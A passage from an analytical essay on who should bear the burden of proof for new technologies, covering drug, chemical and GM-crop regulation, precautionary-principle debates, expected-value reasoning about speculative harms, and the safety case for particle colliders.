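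| US genetically modified crops | The developer must satisfy the Department of Agriculture that the crop is not a plant pest; food regulators must show that a food is unsafe | Before unrestricted planting; after the food goes on sale |
| EU genetically modified crops | The developer must supply evidence of safety and win approval | Before planting or sale, and again within ten years |

American law has put the burden of proof on drug companies since 1938, when Congress required them to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1937, a company had killed more than a hundred people by dissolving an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and no law had required it to test the mixture first. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove in controlled studies that a drug works before they could sell it. Jasanoff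 notes in *Citizens At Risk* that American drugs and pesticides both need approval before sale, and that people who think a product has injured them can still sue afterwards. Lin's generalisation is too broad because it does not hold for drugs or pesticides.

But the Food and Drug Administration asks only whether a pill is safe and effective, not whether the country needs another sleeping pill or whether people would sleep better if they worked shorter hours. Drug law thus reverses the legal default but not the agenda default. The same is true of pesticide law, which would cover the weedkiller in the United States. The company would need a licence to sell it, though the Environmental Protection Agency can waive the requirement to prove that it kills weeds.

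For industrial chemicals, Lin is right about the law in force when he wrote. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals on the market without review. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before starting production but did not have to test it, and the agency estimated that only about 15 per cent of notices included any health or safety test data. The agency could order tests only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that exposure was substantial, and it often lacked the data to show either. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most uses of asbestos. A federal court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not proved that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. Over the law's first three decades, the agency restricted just five existing chemicals or groups of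 chemicals.

The 2016 reform changed what happens when a chemical's risks are unknown. A company can no longer start making a new chemical just because the agency's deadline has passed. Officials must first reach a finding, and if they have too little information, they must restrict the chemical until they get more. They can also order tests without first showing a risk. The agency still has the burden of proof for existing chemicals, but that burden is lighter because Congress dropped the requirement to choose the least burdensome remedy and told officials to judge a chemical's risk without considering costs. In 2024 the agency issued a new ban on the one type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

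The European Union went further with REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which rests partly on the precautionary principle and has the motto "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply information about its hazards, with more tests required for larger quantities. Substances already on the market had to meet the same requirement, in stages that ended in 2018. Officials check that each file is complete but examine only some files closely, so registration does not amount to approval. A company whose file is complete and raises no alarm can sell the substance, and officials who want to restrict it must then make the case against it. Companies can use the especially dangerous substances on an official list only if they persuade the European Commission to authorise their use.

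The two sides disagree most about genetically modified crops. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws rather than treat the process as a special danger. The Food and Drug Administration announced in 1992 that it would treat most foods from these crops like other foods, and invited developers to consult it voluntarily. Jasanoff and her co-authors complain in Issues in Science and Technology that officials approved the crops with little public notice, and that activists had to sue before agencies carried out environmental reviews the law required.

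In Europe a developer needs approval before planting or selling a GM crop, and national governments vote on it. They approved no new crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 a member state has also been able to forbid planting on its territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy, even if the crop is safe. Seventeen of the 28 members did so for all or most of their land in the first year. Governments using this power come close to asking whether their country wants the technology at all. Britain had put much the same question to the public in its "GM Nation?" consultation, which found a lot of opposition and little support for the crops. Joyner (2016), reviewing *The Ethics of Invention* for Times Higher Education, notes that Jasanoff approves of the consultation and that Tony Blair's government did not want to hear the answer.

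Each country picks its default one technology at a time, and Europeans are not always more cautious than Americans. In *Citizens At Risk* Jasanoff describes Britain as more permissive than the United States on embryo research. In January 2001 the House of Lords voted overwhelmingly to let scientists create embryos for research, and that July the US House of Representatives voted to ban all cloning, including cloning for therapy. The claim that law presumes in favour of change is therefore false in general, but it is accurate for American chemicals law from 1976 to 2016 and for much of American food law on engineered crops. The agenda default is more widespread, because even a strict licensing system seldom gives anyone a chance to ask what a product is for.

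### The case for going ahead

Many people would defend a presumption in favour of change where it exists. The oldest reason is freedom. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1869 that the burden of proof lies with those who are against liberty, and a farmer who wants to try a new plough should not need a committee's approval. The argument is weaker when the farmer's weedkiller drifts onto a neighbour's beans, because the neighbour also has a claim to be left alone. In an interview for Mother Jones' *Technological Innovation Doesn't Have to Make Us Less Human* (2016), Jasanoff suggested that people accept technologies they find liberating, such as mobile phones, and resist those that feel like a form of control. Her example of control was seed engineered to produce sterile plants, which stops farmers from saving seed for the next year. The example illustrates the feeling fairly, although companies never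 brought such seed to market.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave a different reason in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people find out what is dangerous mainly by trying things. A society that permits no trial without a guarantee against error makes fewer mistakes, but it learns less and never discovers the safer products that some of the trials would have led to. He preferred resilience (the capacity to notice trouble and recover from it) to anticipation (the attempt to prevent trouble). He allowed that anticipation works better where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

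The history of air pollution mostly supports him. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people did clean up cars, but only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Regulators in rich countries have often lagged behind a technology and then caught up. The article says this works only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or permanent damage. It also describes a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge identified. While a technology is new, people know too little about its effects to control it well. By the time they know enough, businesses and their customers depend on it and will fight the controls.

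Trial and error also requires somebody to recognise the error. According to Lin, biologists warned about the insecticide DDT from the outset, but the United States banned it only after three decades of heavy use. Similarly, when nobody knows how many fish can be caught sustainably, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and boats catch too many.

Jasanoff offers banking as a counterexample. In the years before 2008, Icelandic banks built up enormous foreign debts, and the three biggest collapsed. The governor of India's central bank, Y. V. Reddy, held Indian banks to stricter standards and kept them out of the new debt products. Their short-term profits suffered, but after the crash one of his former critics in the industry said, "He saved us." This is good evidence against allowing every trial to go ahead when one firm's error can ruin the others. It is weaker evidence for caution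 in general, because cases in which regulators blocked a harmless product are rarely written about.

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, turned Wildavsky's argument into a policy. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he proposed that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless critics make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Society can deal with other problems if they arise. His favourite example is the internet, which grew quickly in the United States after politicians in the 1990s chose not to make its builders ask for permission. The policy suits software, which a programmer can often fix or withdraw in an afternoon, but not chemicals that persist in the environment. Thierer's exception for serious harm recognises this difference in principle, but it requires critics to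 prove the harm, and they may have neither the money nor the data to do so, while the company usually has both. Lin adds that the profit motive discourages companies from looking for bad news about their own products.

The hardest argument for Jasanoff to answer is that delay also does harm. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell by more than half after the law of 1962, and he concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. It is disputable how much of the fall the law caused, because fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too. But his basic point is sound. When an official delays a good drug, people die of the disease they already had, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the delay, whereas newspapers report the victims of a dangerous drug that was approved.

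Whether to wait depends on the expected harm of each choice. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it was sound, but has a probability p of a hidden fault that would kill 30,000 people before doctors noticed. A two-year trial would reveal the fault. Selling the drug now would cause 30,000 × p deaths on average. Waiting would allow 2,000 preventable deaths if the drug was sound, or 2,000 × (1 − p) on average. The two are equal when p is one in sixteen, about 6 per cent, so the company should sell at once if the probability is 2 per cent and wait if it is 15 per cent. If nobody can say which of those figures is closer, the calculation can't settle the question, and the outcome depends on the legal default. Thalidomide was a case of this kind. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept sending the application back for more data without knowing that the drug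 caused birth defects. Her delay kept it off the American market while about 10,000 children elsewhere were born with severe damage.

Jasanoff does not make this calculation. In her 2020 article on the human genome, she wrote that deliberation "can afford to be as slow as it needs to be". She may be right about embryo editing, because most couples who fear passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead, but the same rule would be terrible for a new antibiotic.

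### Do people favour the status quo?

Defenders of new technology often reply that the real bias is against change. There is good evidence that people prefer to keep what they have. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had been given, although students with a free choice split almost evenly between the two. The chart that Stephen Breyer cited, in which people rank unfamiliar risks above familiar ones, fits this pattern.

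Bias in judging risk may have done the most harm in the case of nuclear power. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and around 4,000 more will probably die early of cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. On those figures, the United States could have replaced its coal plants with Soviet-style reactors, suffered three Chernobyls a year, and still had slightly fewer deaths. This comparison leaves out the evacuated towns, which matter a great deal, but it suggests that the public judged the new technology far more strictly than the old one.

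In a 2006 paper, *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias. Many people think it would be bad to raise human intelligence by medical means. Bostrom and Ord would ask them whether it would be good to lower it a little. If they say that would also be bad, they are claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. That would be a surprising coincidence, since nobody chose the present level for its good effects. Unless they can explain it, we should suspect that they prefer the present level because it is the present one.

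There can be good reasons to prefer the status quo. Change itself can be disruptive or risky, and evolution may already have produced a balance that is hard to improve. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a second test to separate these reasons from bias. Suppose a poison in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors prevent the loss with a lasting treatment that raises intelligence. Later the poison disappears, leaving people cleverer than before. Someone who would not undo the treatment at that point, but who opposed the same increase when no poison was involved, was probably favouring the status quo rather than responding to any danger in being cleverer.

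The first test does little to weaken Jasanoff's argument. A critic who opposes the new weedkiller because it would make farming more industrial usually wants farming to be less industrial than it is now, and so is not defending the present. Jasanoff told Mother Jones that she does not want science to stop and that people should disrupt unjust structures. She objected to spreading something as fast and as widely as possible just because it is new.

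Her appeal to continuity is easier to object to. Suppose farmers in some region have bought their seed from companies for fifty years, and a reformer wants them to go back to saving their own. If continuity has value, it now counts in favour of the companies. Jasanoff could accept that, since upsetting people's lives harms them whichever way the change runs. But then she cannot use continuity to decide which way of farming is better. It is a reason to introduce a change slowly and compensate the people who lose by it. To reject the change altogether, she would need another argument, such as one about justice.

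Jasanoff's opponents are less consistent than she is. Anyone who thought change was good in itself would have to welcome a technology's removal as warmly as its arrival, but the companies that fought the asbestos ban for a decade wanted to keep what was already on the market. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 helped them do so. It required notice for new chemicals but let 62,000 old ones stay in use unexamined, although some of the new ones might have been safer replacements. It is too generous to call this a presumption in favour of change, because a product became the status quo once it was on sale, and the burden then fell on anyone who wanted to change it.

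The reversal test works best for things that people can turn up or down, such as the amount of weedkiller on a field. It works less well for an engineered plant that can spread in the wild. Officials who wait a year can still release the plant later, but once they release it they may never be able to remove it. They can therefore have a good reason to wait even if they have no preference for the status quo.

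## Speculative harms and when they may be discounted

People often tell officials who want to wait for more evidence that the harm in question is speculative, a word that makes the fear sound idle. They use the word for at least four different shortcomings, and a harm can have one without the others.

Some harms are speculative only because nobody has observed them yet. Every harm from a new product is unobserved on its first day, so this is hardly a reason to dismiss one. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, eleven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Other harms have no known mechanism. In the 1840s deaths on a Vienna maternity ward fell steeply after the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had the doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime. He could not explain the effect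 in terms his colleagues accepted, and many of them ignored him.

People may also know what could go wrong but disagree about how likely it is. NASA's managers told the inquiry into the Challenger disaster that they aimed for a risk of one lost shuttle in 100,000 flights. The engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100, as Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

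Finally, a harm may depend on how people will behave. Erik Parens gives an example in The Hastings Center's *Gene Editing, "Cultural Harms," and Oversight Mechanisms*. In 1980 three religious leaders wrote to President Carter that genetic engineering needed oversight, because some people would use it to "correct" others to fit their own vision of humanity. A presidential commission replied in its 1982 report, *Splicing Life*. According to a later National Academies report that Parens quotes, the commission wanted consequences to be "more concrete and near-term, not speculative". It therefore set aside what Parens calls cultural harms, which occur when a technology works as intended but people's use of it makes lives worse. The commission had a practical reason, since a regulator can test whether a gene therapy kills patients but not whether it will make parents less accepting of their children.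 Parens ends up doubting that any oversight body could manage such harms, though a harm that is hard to regulate may still be likely.

In a passage from *The Ethics of Invention* (p. 251) that Goñi quotes, Jasanoff criticises experts for whom "what cannot (yet) be done is not considered worth worrying about". She objects to a "tacit slippage between is and ought", in which people treat any departure from scientists' common sense as fictional or fantastic. The "yet" matters because what cannot be done today is often what a laboratory is trying to do and has promised its funders. Scientists have a good reason not to worry about a project's effects if they really expect it to fail, but not if they expect it to succeed.

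### Benefits can be speculative too

All four complaints can be made about the weedkiller's benefits. No farm has yet had the higher yields. The company may have seen crops grow better in trials without knowing why. Its economists and the farmers' union may disagree about how likely the gain is on poor soil. The gain also depends on how farmers behave, because if they all spray the same compound every year, resistant weeds will spread and yields will fall again.

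In one real case, research on bird flu, the benefits and harms were about equally speculative. Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, describes how the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced in 2011 that his team had made the H5N1 virus spread easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, reported a similar result. Estimates of the share of infected people H5N1 kills ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, and a disaster would have required a laboratory accident or a skilled terrorist. The researchers wanted to find out how easily the virus could become more dangerous on its own. That knowledge would save lives only if the virus changed in the same way in nature and health officials noticed and acted in time.

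The US biosecurity board advised the journals to leave out the methods, then reversed itself four months later. A formal analysis of risks and benefits did not end the dispute. Rozell thinks this is partly because nobody has a reliable way to value research. Analysts can count jobs, papers or patents, or ask experts, but they cannot put the results on one scale. An official who excluded every speculative risk and benefit would have had very few of either left to weigh.

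### What it costs to ignore an undemonstrated harm

Suppose a product has a 90 per cent chance of a benefit worth 100 units, and a 3 per cent chance of a harm worth 5,000. The units could be lives or money, as long as they are the same for both. The expected result is

0.90 × 100 − 0.03 × 5,000 = 90 − 150 = −60

If a regulator ignores any harm that nobody has demonstrated, the second term disappears and the product scores +90. If the regulator approves a hundred unrelated products of this kind, the public should expect about 9,000 units of benefit and 15,000 of harm. About three of the products will cause all of the harm, so anyone who warned against a given product had a 97 per cent chance of appearing to be wrong.

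To find the probability of harm at which the product breaks even, set the expected harm equal to the expected benefit:

p × 5,000 = 90, so p = 90 / 5,000 = 0.018, or 1.8 per cent

More generally, if a benefit B has probability q and the harm is H, the break-even probability is qB/H. A harm ten times as large lowers it to 0.18 per cent. Price's slogan for this is "Big bang, low bar". If the probability of the promised benefit is 50 per cent instead of 90, the break-even probability also falls, to 1 per cent.

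Rejecting a product over a 3 per cent chance of harm can be consistent with the 95 per cent confidence that scientists usually want before they report an effect, because the confidence level is not the probability of harm. It means that a test will wrongly indicate harm for 5 per cent of harmless products. To work out the probability of harm after a test, one also needs to know how common harmful products are and how many of them the test detects.

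If 300 of 10,000 products like the one above are harmful, a small safety study that catches only 30 per cent of the harmful ones will raise 90 correct alarms and 485 false ones. A product that fails the test at 95 per cent confidence therefore has only about a 16 per cent chance of being harmful. Among the 9,425 products that pass, 210 are harmful, or 2.2 per cent, which is above the break-even point. A product that passes has an expected value of 90 − 111 = −21, so the regulator should still turn it down.

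With a larger study that detects 80 per cent of harmful products, only 0.65 per cent of those that pass are harmful, and the expected value rises to about +58. A test that finds no harm may therefore be an excellent or a poor reason to go ahead, depending on whether it would have found the harm had there been any.

Figures like the 3 per cent are often made up, or at best combine the opinions of a few experts. But a regulator who approves the product without naming a figure has acted as if the probability were below 1.8 per cent, which is also a guess.

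### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much more confident that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

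Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept anything, because they can report the probability that the drug is toxic and let doctors decide what to do. But Rudner had argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is the right one, and needs enough evidence for that too.

In 2000 Heather Douglas showed that the problem begins much earlier, when scientists record their data. One of her examples was a 1970s study in which researchers fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists who later examined the same liver slides disagreed about how many showed tumours, and a panel commissioned by the paper industry counted the fewest. A pathologist who calls a doubtful slide a tumour risks needless regulation, while one who calls it healthy tissue risks preventable cancers. The pathologist could record the slide as doubtful, as Jeffrey might suggest, but a long study contains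 so many of these choices that no regulator could review them all.

Price quotes Douglas on two institutions that handle errors differently. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it misses as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free so that it convicts as few innocent people as possible. Price concludes that when one error is worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal too.

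If inductive risk is a real consideration, uneven standards of evidence are sometimes right, which is awkward for Jasanoff as well as for her opponents. Part of her case is that people believe in benefits more readily than in harms, which sounds unfair. But a regulator should demand good evidence of a side effect before blocking a new antibiotic for a deadly infection. Her complaint is justified only when the standards are uneven in the wrong direction, as when officials want near-certainty about a vast harm but take a modest benefit on trust.

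### Nordmann's "if and then"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks people already spend too much time on remote technologies. In *If and Then* (2007), he objects to arguments that begin with something barely possible and end with something urgent. For example, it is reasonable to say that if people could stop ageing altogether, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But that statement can lose its "if" and become the claim that anyone who doubts the research now is an accomplice to murder.

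Another of Nordmann's examples comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers. Paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. According to the minutes, "a similar rate of progress" would put the speed of natural speech within reach by 2020. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

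He worries mainly that such arguments require us to take an incredible future on trust, and that they use up scarce ethical concern. Attention to immortality leaves less for existing problems, such as whether tiny manufactured particles are toxic. He also accuses Bostrom and Ord, who devised the reversal test, of shifting the burden of proof onto people who decline to prepare for enhanced intelligence. The accusation is only partly fair, because their test concerns whether more intelligence would be good, and they could apply it even if no one ever found a way to provide it.

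Nordmann blames enthusiasts as much as critics for treating hypothetical technologies as if they were certain to arrive. A company does this when it raises money by promising to abolish ageing, as does a critic who demands a law against it. He wants us to ask why we should accept a promised future now, which is close to Jasanoff's question about what a technology is for.

The British philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the worry about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists avoided every unlikely scenario, they would leave scientists without guidance and give up some of their most important work. She thought they should attend to what is most valuable, and that a severe enough harm may deserve preparation even if it is improbable. Her reply fits the break-even formula, in which a low probability reduces the weight given to a harm but can never by itself justify dismissing it.

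In a later discussion paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann answers that he does not object to thought experiments, since nobody mistakes them for forecasts. He also accepts preparing for familiar kinds of surprise. Firefighters, for example, train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant because aircraft do crash. But he rejects attempts to foresee a world that a new technology has transformed. He notes that fracking caught officials by surprise while they were looking for the next scientific breakthrough in energy, although the idea was not new. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies that this view of anticipation is too narrow, because people can also use imagined futures to examine the promises that companies and governments are already acting on, without claiming to know what will happen.

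Roache has the stronger argument on principle, but Nordmann is right that somebody has to ration attention. Limited attention justifies spending much less time on a remote harm, but not discounting it entirely. Nordmann's own examples also show how hard it is to tell which futures are incredible. By 2023, implanted electrodes let paralysed patients communicate at between a third and a half of the speed of ordinary conversation, so the workshop had been too optimistic but not absurd. He also treated Bostrom's suggestion that machines might match human intelligence by 2050 as incredible, though few people who work on AI would call it that today.

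### Invented catastrophes

Roache's advice causes problems if there is no limit on the value at stake. Suppose a critic claims that the product in the worked example has a one in a trillion chance of causing a harm of a million billion units. The expected harm is 1,000 units, far more than the expected benefit of 90. Nobody can measure a probability of one in a trillion, and the critic can easily add three more zeros to the harm. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a wallet by promising a fantastic reward. Someone who always accepted such reasoning would let whoever imagined the largest harm or reward control their decisions.

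The computer scientist Scott Aaronson parodied the demand for proof of safety when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. In *Better safe than sorry* he demanded that physicists switch it on at once and keep it running until someone proved that it was safe to turn off. His mock justification was that nobody could rule out aliens visiting next year and being unimpressed that humans had not yet produced a Higgs boson.

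Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss a similar worry about dropping a pencil. No one can prove that dropping it will not destroy the world, but no one has any idea how it would, so failing to drop it seems just as likely to end the world. The two expected losses therefore cancel out. Aaronson's example of the aliens offsets a wholly invented fear about a collider in the same way.

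Speculative harms from acting and from not acting can be treated as cancelling out as long as there is no evidence for either. Once somebody describes a plausible mechanism or observes something odd, the harm becomes more likely if we act than if we do not, and the losses no longer cancel. Semmelweis had no mechanism, but he did have the death records of a hospital ward, whereas Pascal's mugger has no evidence at all. Price would rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. This is a sensible first filter, though it would have screened out a few people who were right.

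### Precaution has risks of its own

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a rule against any step that might do serious harm would forbid everything, including precautions. If officials ban the weedkiller, farmers may go back to an older poison or plough more often, and rain will wash away more soil. Patients can also die while a regulator delays a good drug. Sunstein thinks people find such a rule helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They fear losses more than they miss gains, and they trust nature too much.

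Sunstein's objection works against some versions of the precautionary principle but not others. The weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein accepts this version, but officials must still work out which measures to take.

In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strongest versions of this precautionary principle would forbid an activity until its promoters prove it safe. Since no one can prove that about anything, critics conclude that the principle is either too weak to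 be useful or too strong to follow.

The philosopher Daniel Steel tried to avoid this choice in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He says that any use of the principle should specify how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportional, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same rule, applied to the precaution itself, would not forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent options.

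Suppose officials have a rule to ban any product if there is plausible evidence that it could seriously damage the food supply. They ban a weedkiller because it may kill the bees that pollinate orchards. But if equally plausible evidence suggests that the region would lose a third of its grain without the weedkiller, their rule also counts against the ban. They then need another measure, such as forbidding farmers to spray while the trees are in flower. If several measures would work, they should choose the cheapest. If none would, they can ask for stronger evidence on both sides until the rule favours one option.

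Under Steel's method, officials must still judge whether two pieces of evidence are equally plausible, and an official who wanted a particular answer could probably get it. But the method stops anyone from counting speculative harms on only one side, which makes Sunstein's objection a step in the procedure.

### When discounting is justified

Discounting a harm can mean giving it a small weight because it is improbable, as the expected-harm formula does. Calling a harm "speculative" is not enough reason to leave it out of the decision altogether. A harm that nobody has observed may be about to happen, experts can disagree about a risk that is large on any of their estimates, and many harms that depend on human conduct are predictable.

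It is reasonable to drop a harm if there is no evidence or mechanism behind it and the opposite harm is just as plausible, as with the pencil. If there is a mechanism, someone should first have looked where the harm would show up, using a method that would probably have found it. The remaining probability should be below the break-even point, even after allowing for mistakes in the reassuring argument. The decision-maker should also discount benefits that depend on the same unproved assumptions. Even then, it may be worth holding out for better evidence if little would be lost by waiting.

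### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a new collider on Long Island, some people feared that it might create a black hole. Similar fears arose about the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to switch on in 2008. In another disaster scenario, a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. A third involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

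Nobody had observed any of these things, but physicists had proposed mechanisms for all of them in serious papers. Unlike the pencil, these fears therefore needed investigating. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found that a strangelet disaster at Brookhaven required four conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to be dangerous. The collider would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would need a negative charge, since a positively charged lump would repel the nuclei around it. They considered all four conditions unlikely.

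Physicists could also check whether similar collisions had already occurred naturally. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some strike the Earth with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of the Large Hadron Collider had hit the Earth since it formed. The collider's two main detectors expected about 10¹⁷ collisions each. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand such programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

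This argument has a gap when applied to black holes. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any black hole it makes keeps moving at enormous speed and may pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the black holes they make may be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival, like the small safety study, is therefore a test that could have missed the harm.

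Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, found a better test in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even an electrically neutral black hole. They assumed that a tiny black hole would not evaporate, though most physicists expect it to do so almost at once. They also assumed that it would somehow lose its charge, because a charged black hole produced by a cosmic ray would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. If black holes could destroy the Earth before the Sun dies, they would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars much sooner, yet astronomers see some that are at least a billion years old.

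The calculation depends on the distance at which extra dimensions of space would begin to affect gravity. Black holes could grow dangerously fast in the Earth only if that distance was more than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The survival of the stars rules out distances above about 15 ångströms. The margin between these limits is wide, even though Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

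The argument about probability was much less careful. Frank Close, an Oxford physicist, called the idea of a disaster ridiculous. *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, asked whether he meant impossible or only very unlikely, which would not be enough. Kent (2003) showed why in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Arnon Dar and colleagues had used the rarity of exploding stars to argue that the chance of a strangelet disaster at Brookhaven was below 1 in 50 million over ten years, which they called a safe and stringent limit. With six billion people on Earth, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. Dar and colleagues added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years, but over that period their limit allows about a 63 per cent chance that it would destroy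 the Earth.

The figure of 120 deaths was an upper limit on the average toll, and Kent did not present it as an estimate. He complained that nobody had decided in advance how small the risk needed to be. Based on the standards that governments apply to radiation, he thought it should be no more than about one in a million billion per year. Jaffe and colleagues had at first called a much weaker limit comfortable, but they withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

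Ord and colleagues raised the further problem that a safety argument may be wrong. A report that gives a one in a billion chance of disaster really gives the chance if its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The chance of disaster from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Such flaws do happen. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because no one would be left to observe a destroyed Earth. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

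Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and that the chance of a flaw in the argument for its safety was only 1 in 10,000. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

A mistake in a safety case does not make the danger itself any more likely. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the assumptions that would undermine the evidence from the Moon and stars would not make the Brookhaven collider more likely to produce a strangelet. Similarly, even if Giddings and Mangano were wrong about white dwarfs, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right size, and black holes that fail to evaporate but do lose their charge. Physicists know of no consistent theory in which all of this happens.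 Nobody can give an exact probability for the combination, but 0.15 per cent seems far too high.

So it was reasonable to discount this fear. Someone had looked for the harm in the right place, with a test that would have found it, and the remaining possible errors were independent enough of one another to be reassuring. The years of operation since then are weaker evidence of safety than one might think, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.

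The decision process deserves less credit. Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the experiment, but four of the five members of CERN's safety group worked in its own theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the main paper on which the group relied. Nor did anyone apply the same scepticism to the benefits. Some physicists hoped that the collider would reveal extra dimensions, which it would also need to make black holes. Anyone who thought it likely to find extra dimensions could not also have dismissed the black holes as fantasy, though they could still have shown that the black holes were harmless. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but no extra dimensions.

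Physicists have since proposed a collider about seven times as powerful. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) recalculated how many black holes the machine might make, how many the Earth would trap and how quickly those could grow. They did not rely on the earlier reassurance because the evidence from stars changes considerably at higher energies. If there are two extra dimensions, a stable black hole would need at least several hundred thousand years to consume the planet. They excluded stable charged black holes. For neutral ones, the case again depends on what white dwarfs and neutron stars would have stopped.

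## Whether benefits have been easier to foresee than harms

Old forecasts can be used to test Jasanoff's third claim, that people believe in benefits more readily than in harms. If she is right, technologies should often have delivered less than their promoters promised and done more damage than anyone expected. But the forecasters might be partly excused if the same records show that benefits really are easier to foresee, because it would then be sensible to trust a forecast of benefit more than a forecast of harm. The mistake would be to treat unforeseen harms as if they were zero.

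### Forecasts by people who want to build

Bridges, railways and dams are seldom new technologies, but planners have to record estimates of their cost and use before work starts. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared such estimates with the results for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. They used the planners' estimates from the time of the decision to build, and usually measured benefits by the first year's use, such as the number of passengers on a new line.

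On average, the projects cost 39 per cent more than forecast, after inflation, and delivered 6 per cent less benefit. Dividing 1.39 by 0.94 gives 1.48, so the forecast ratio of benefit to cost was about 48 per cent higher than the actual ratio. Railways did worse, costing 40 per cent more than forecast and attracting a third fewer passengers. Flyvbjerg and Bester say that planners typically overestimate the ratio by 50 to 200 per cent, depending on the type of project. But the same calculation gives only about 29 per cent for roads, which supply more than half of the data.

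In four projects out of five, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs, contrary to the economist Albert Hirschman's theory that planners underestimate both and that the benefits compensate for the costs. The theory did hold for Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45 per cent more than forecast but brought 90 per cent more benefit. The forecasts did not improve over the 86 years studied.

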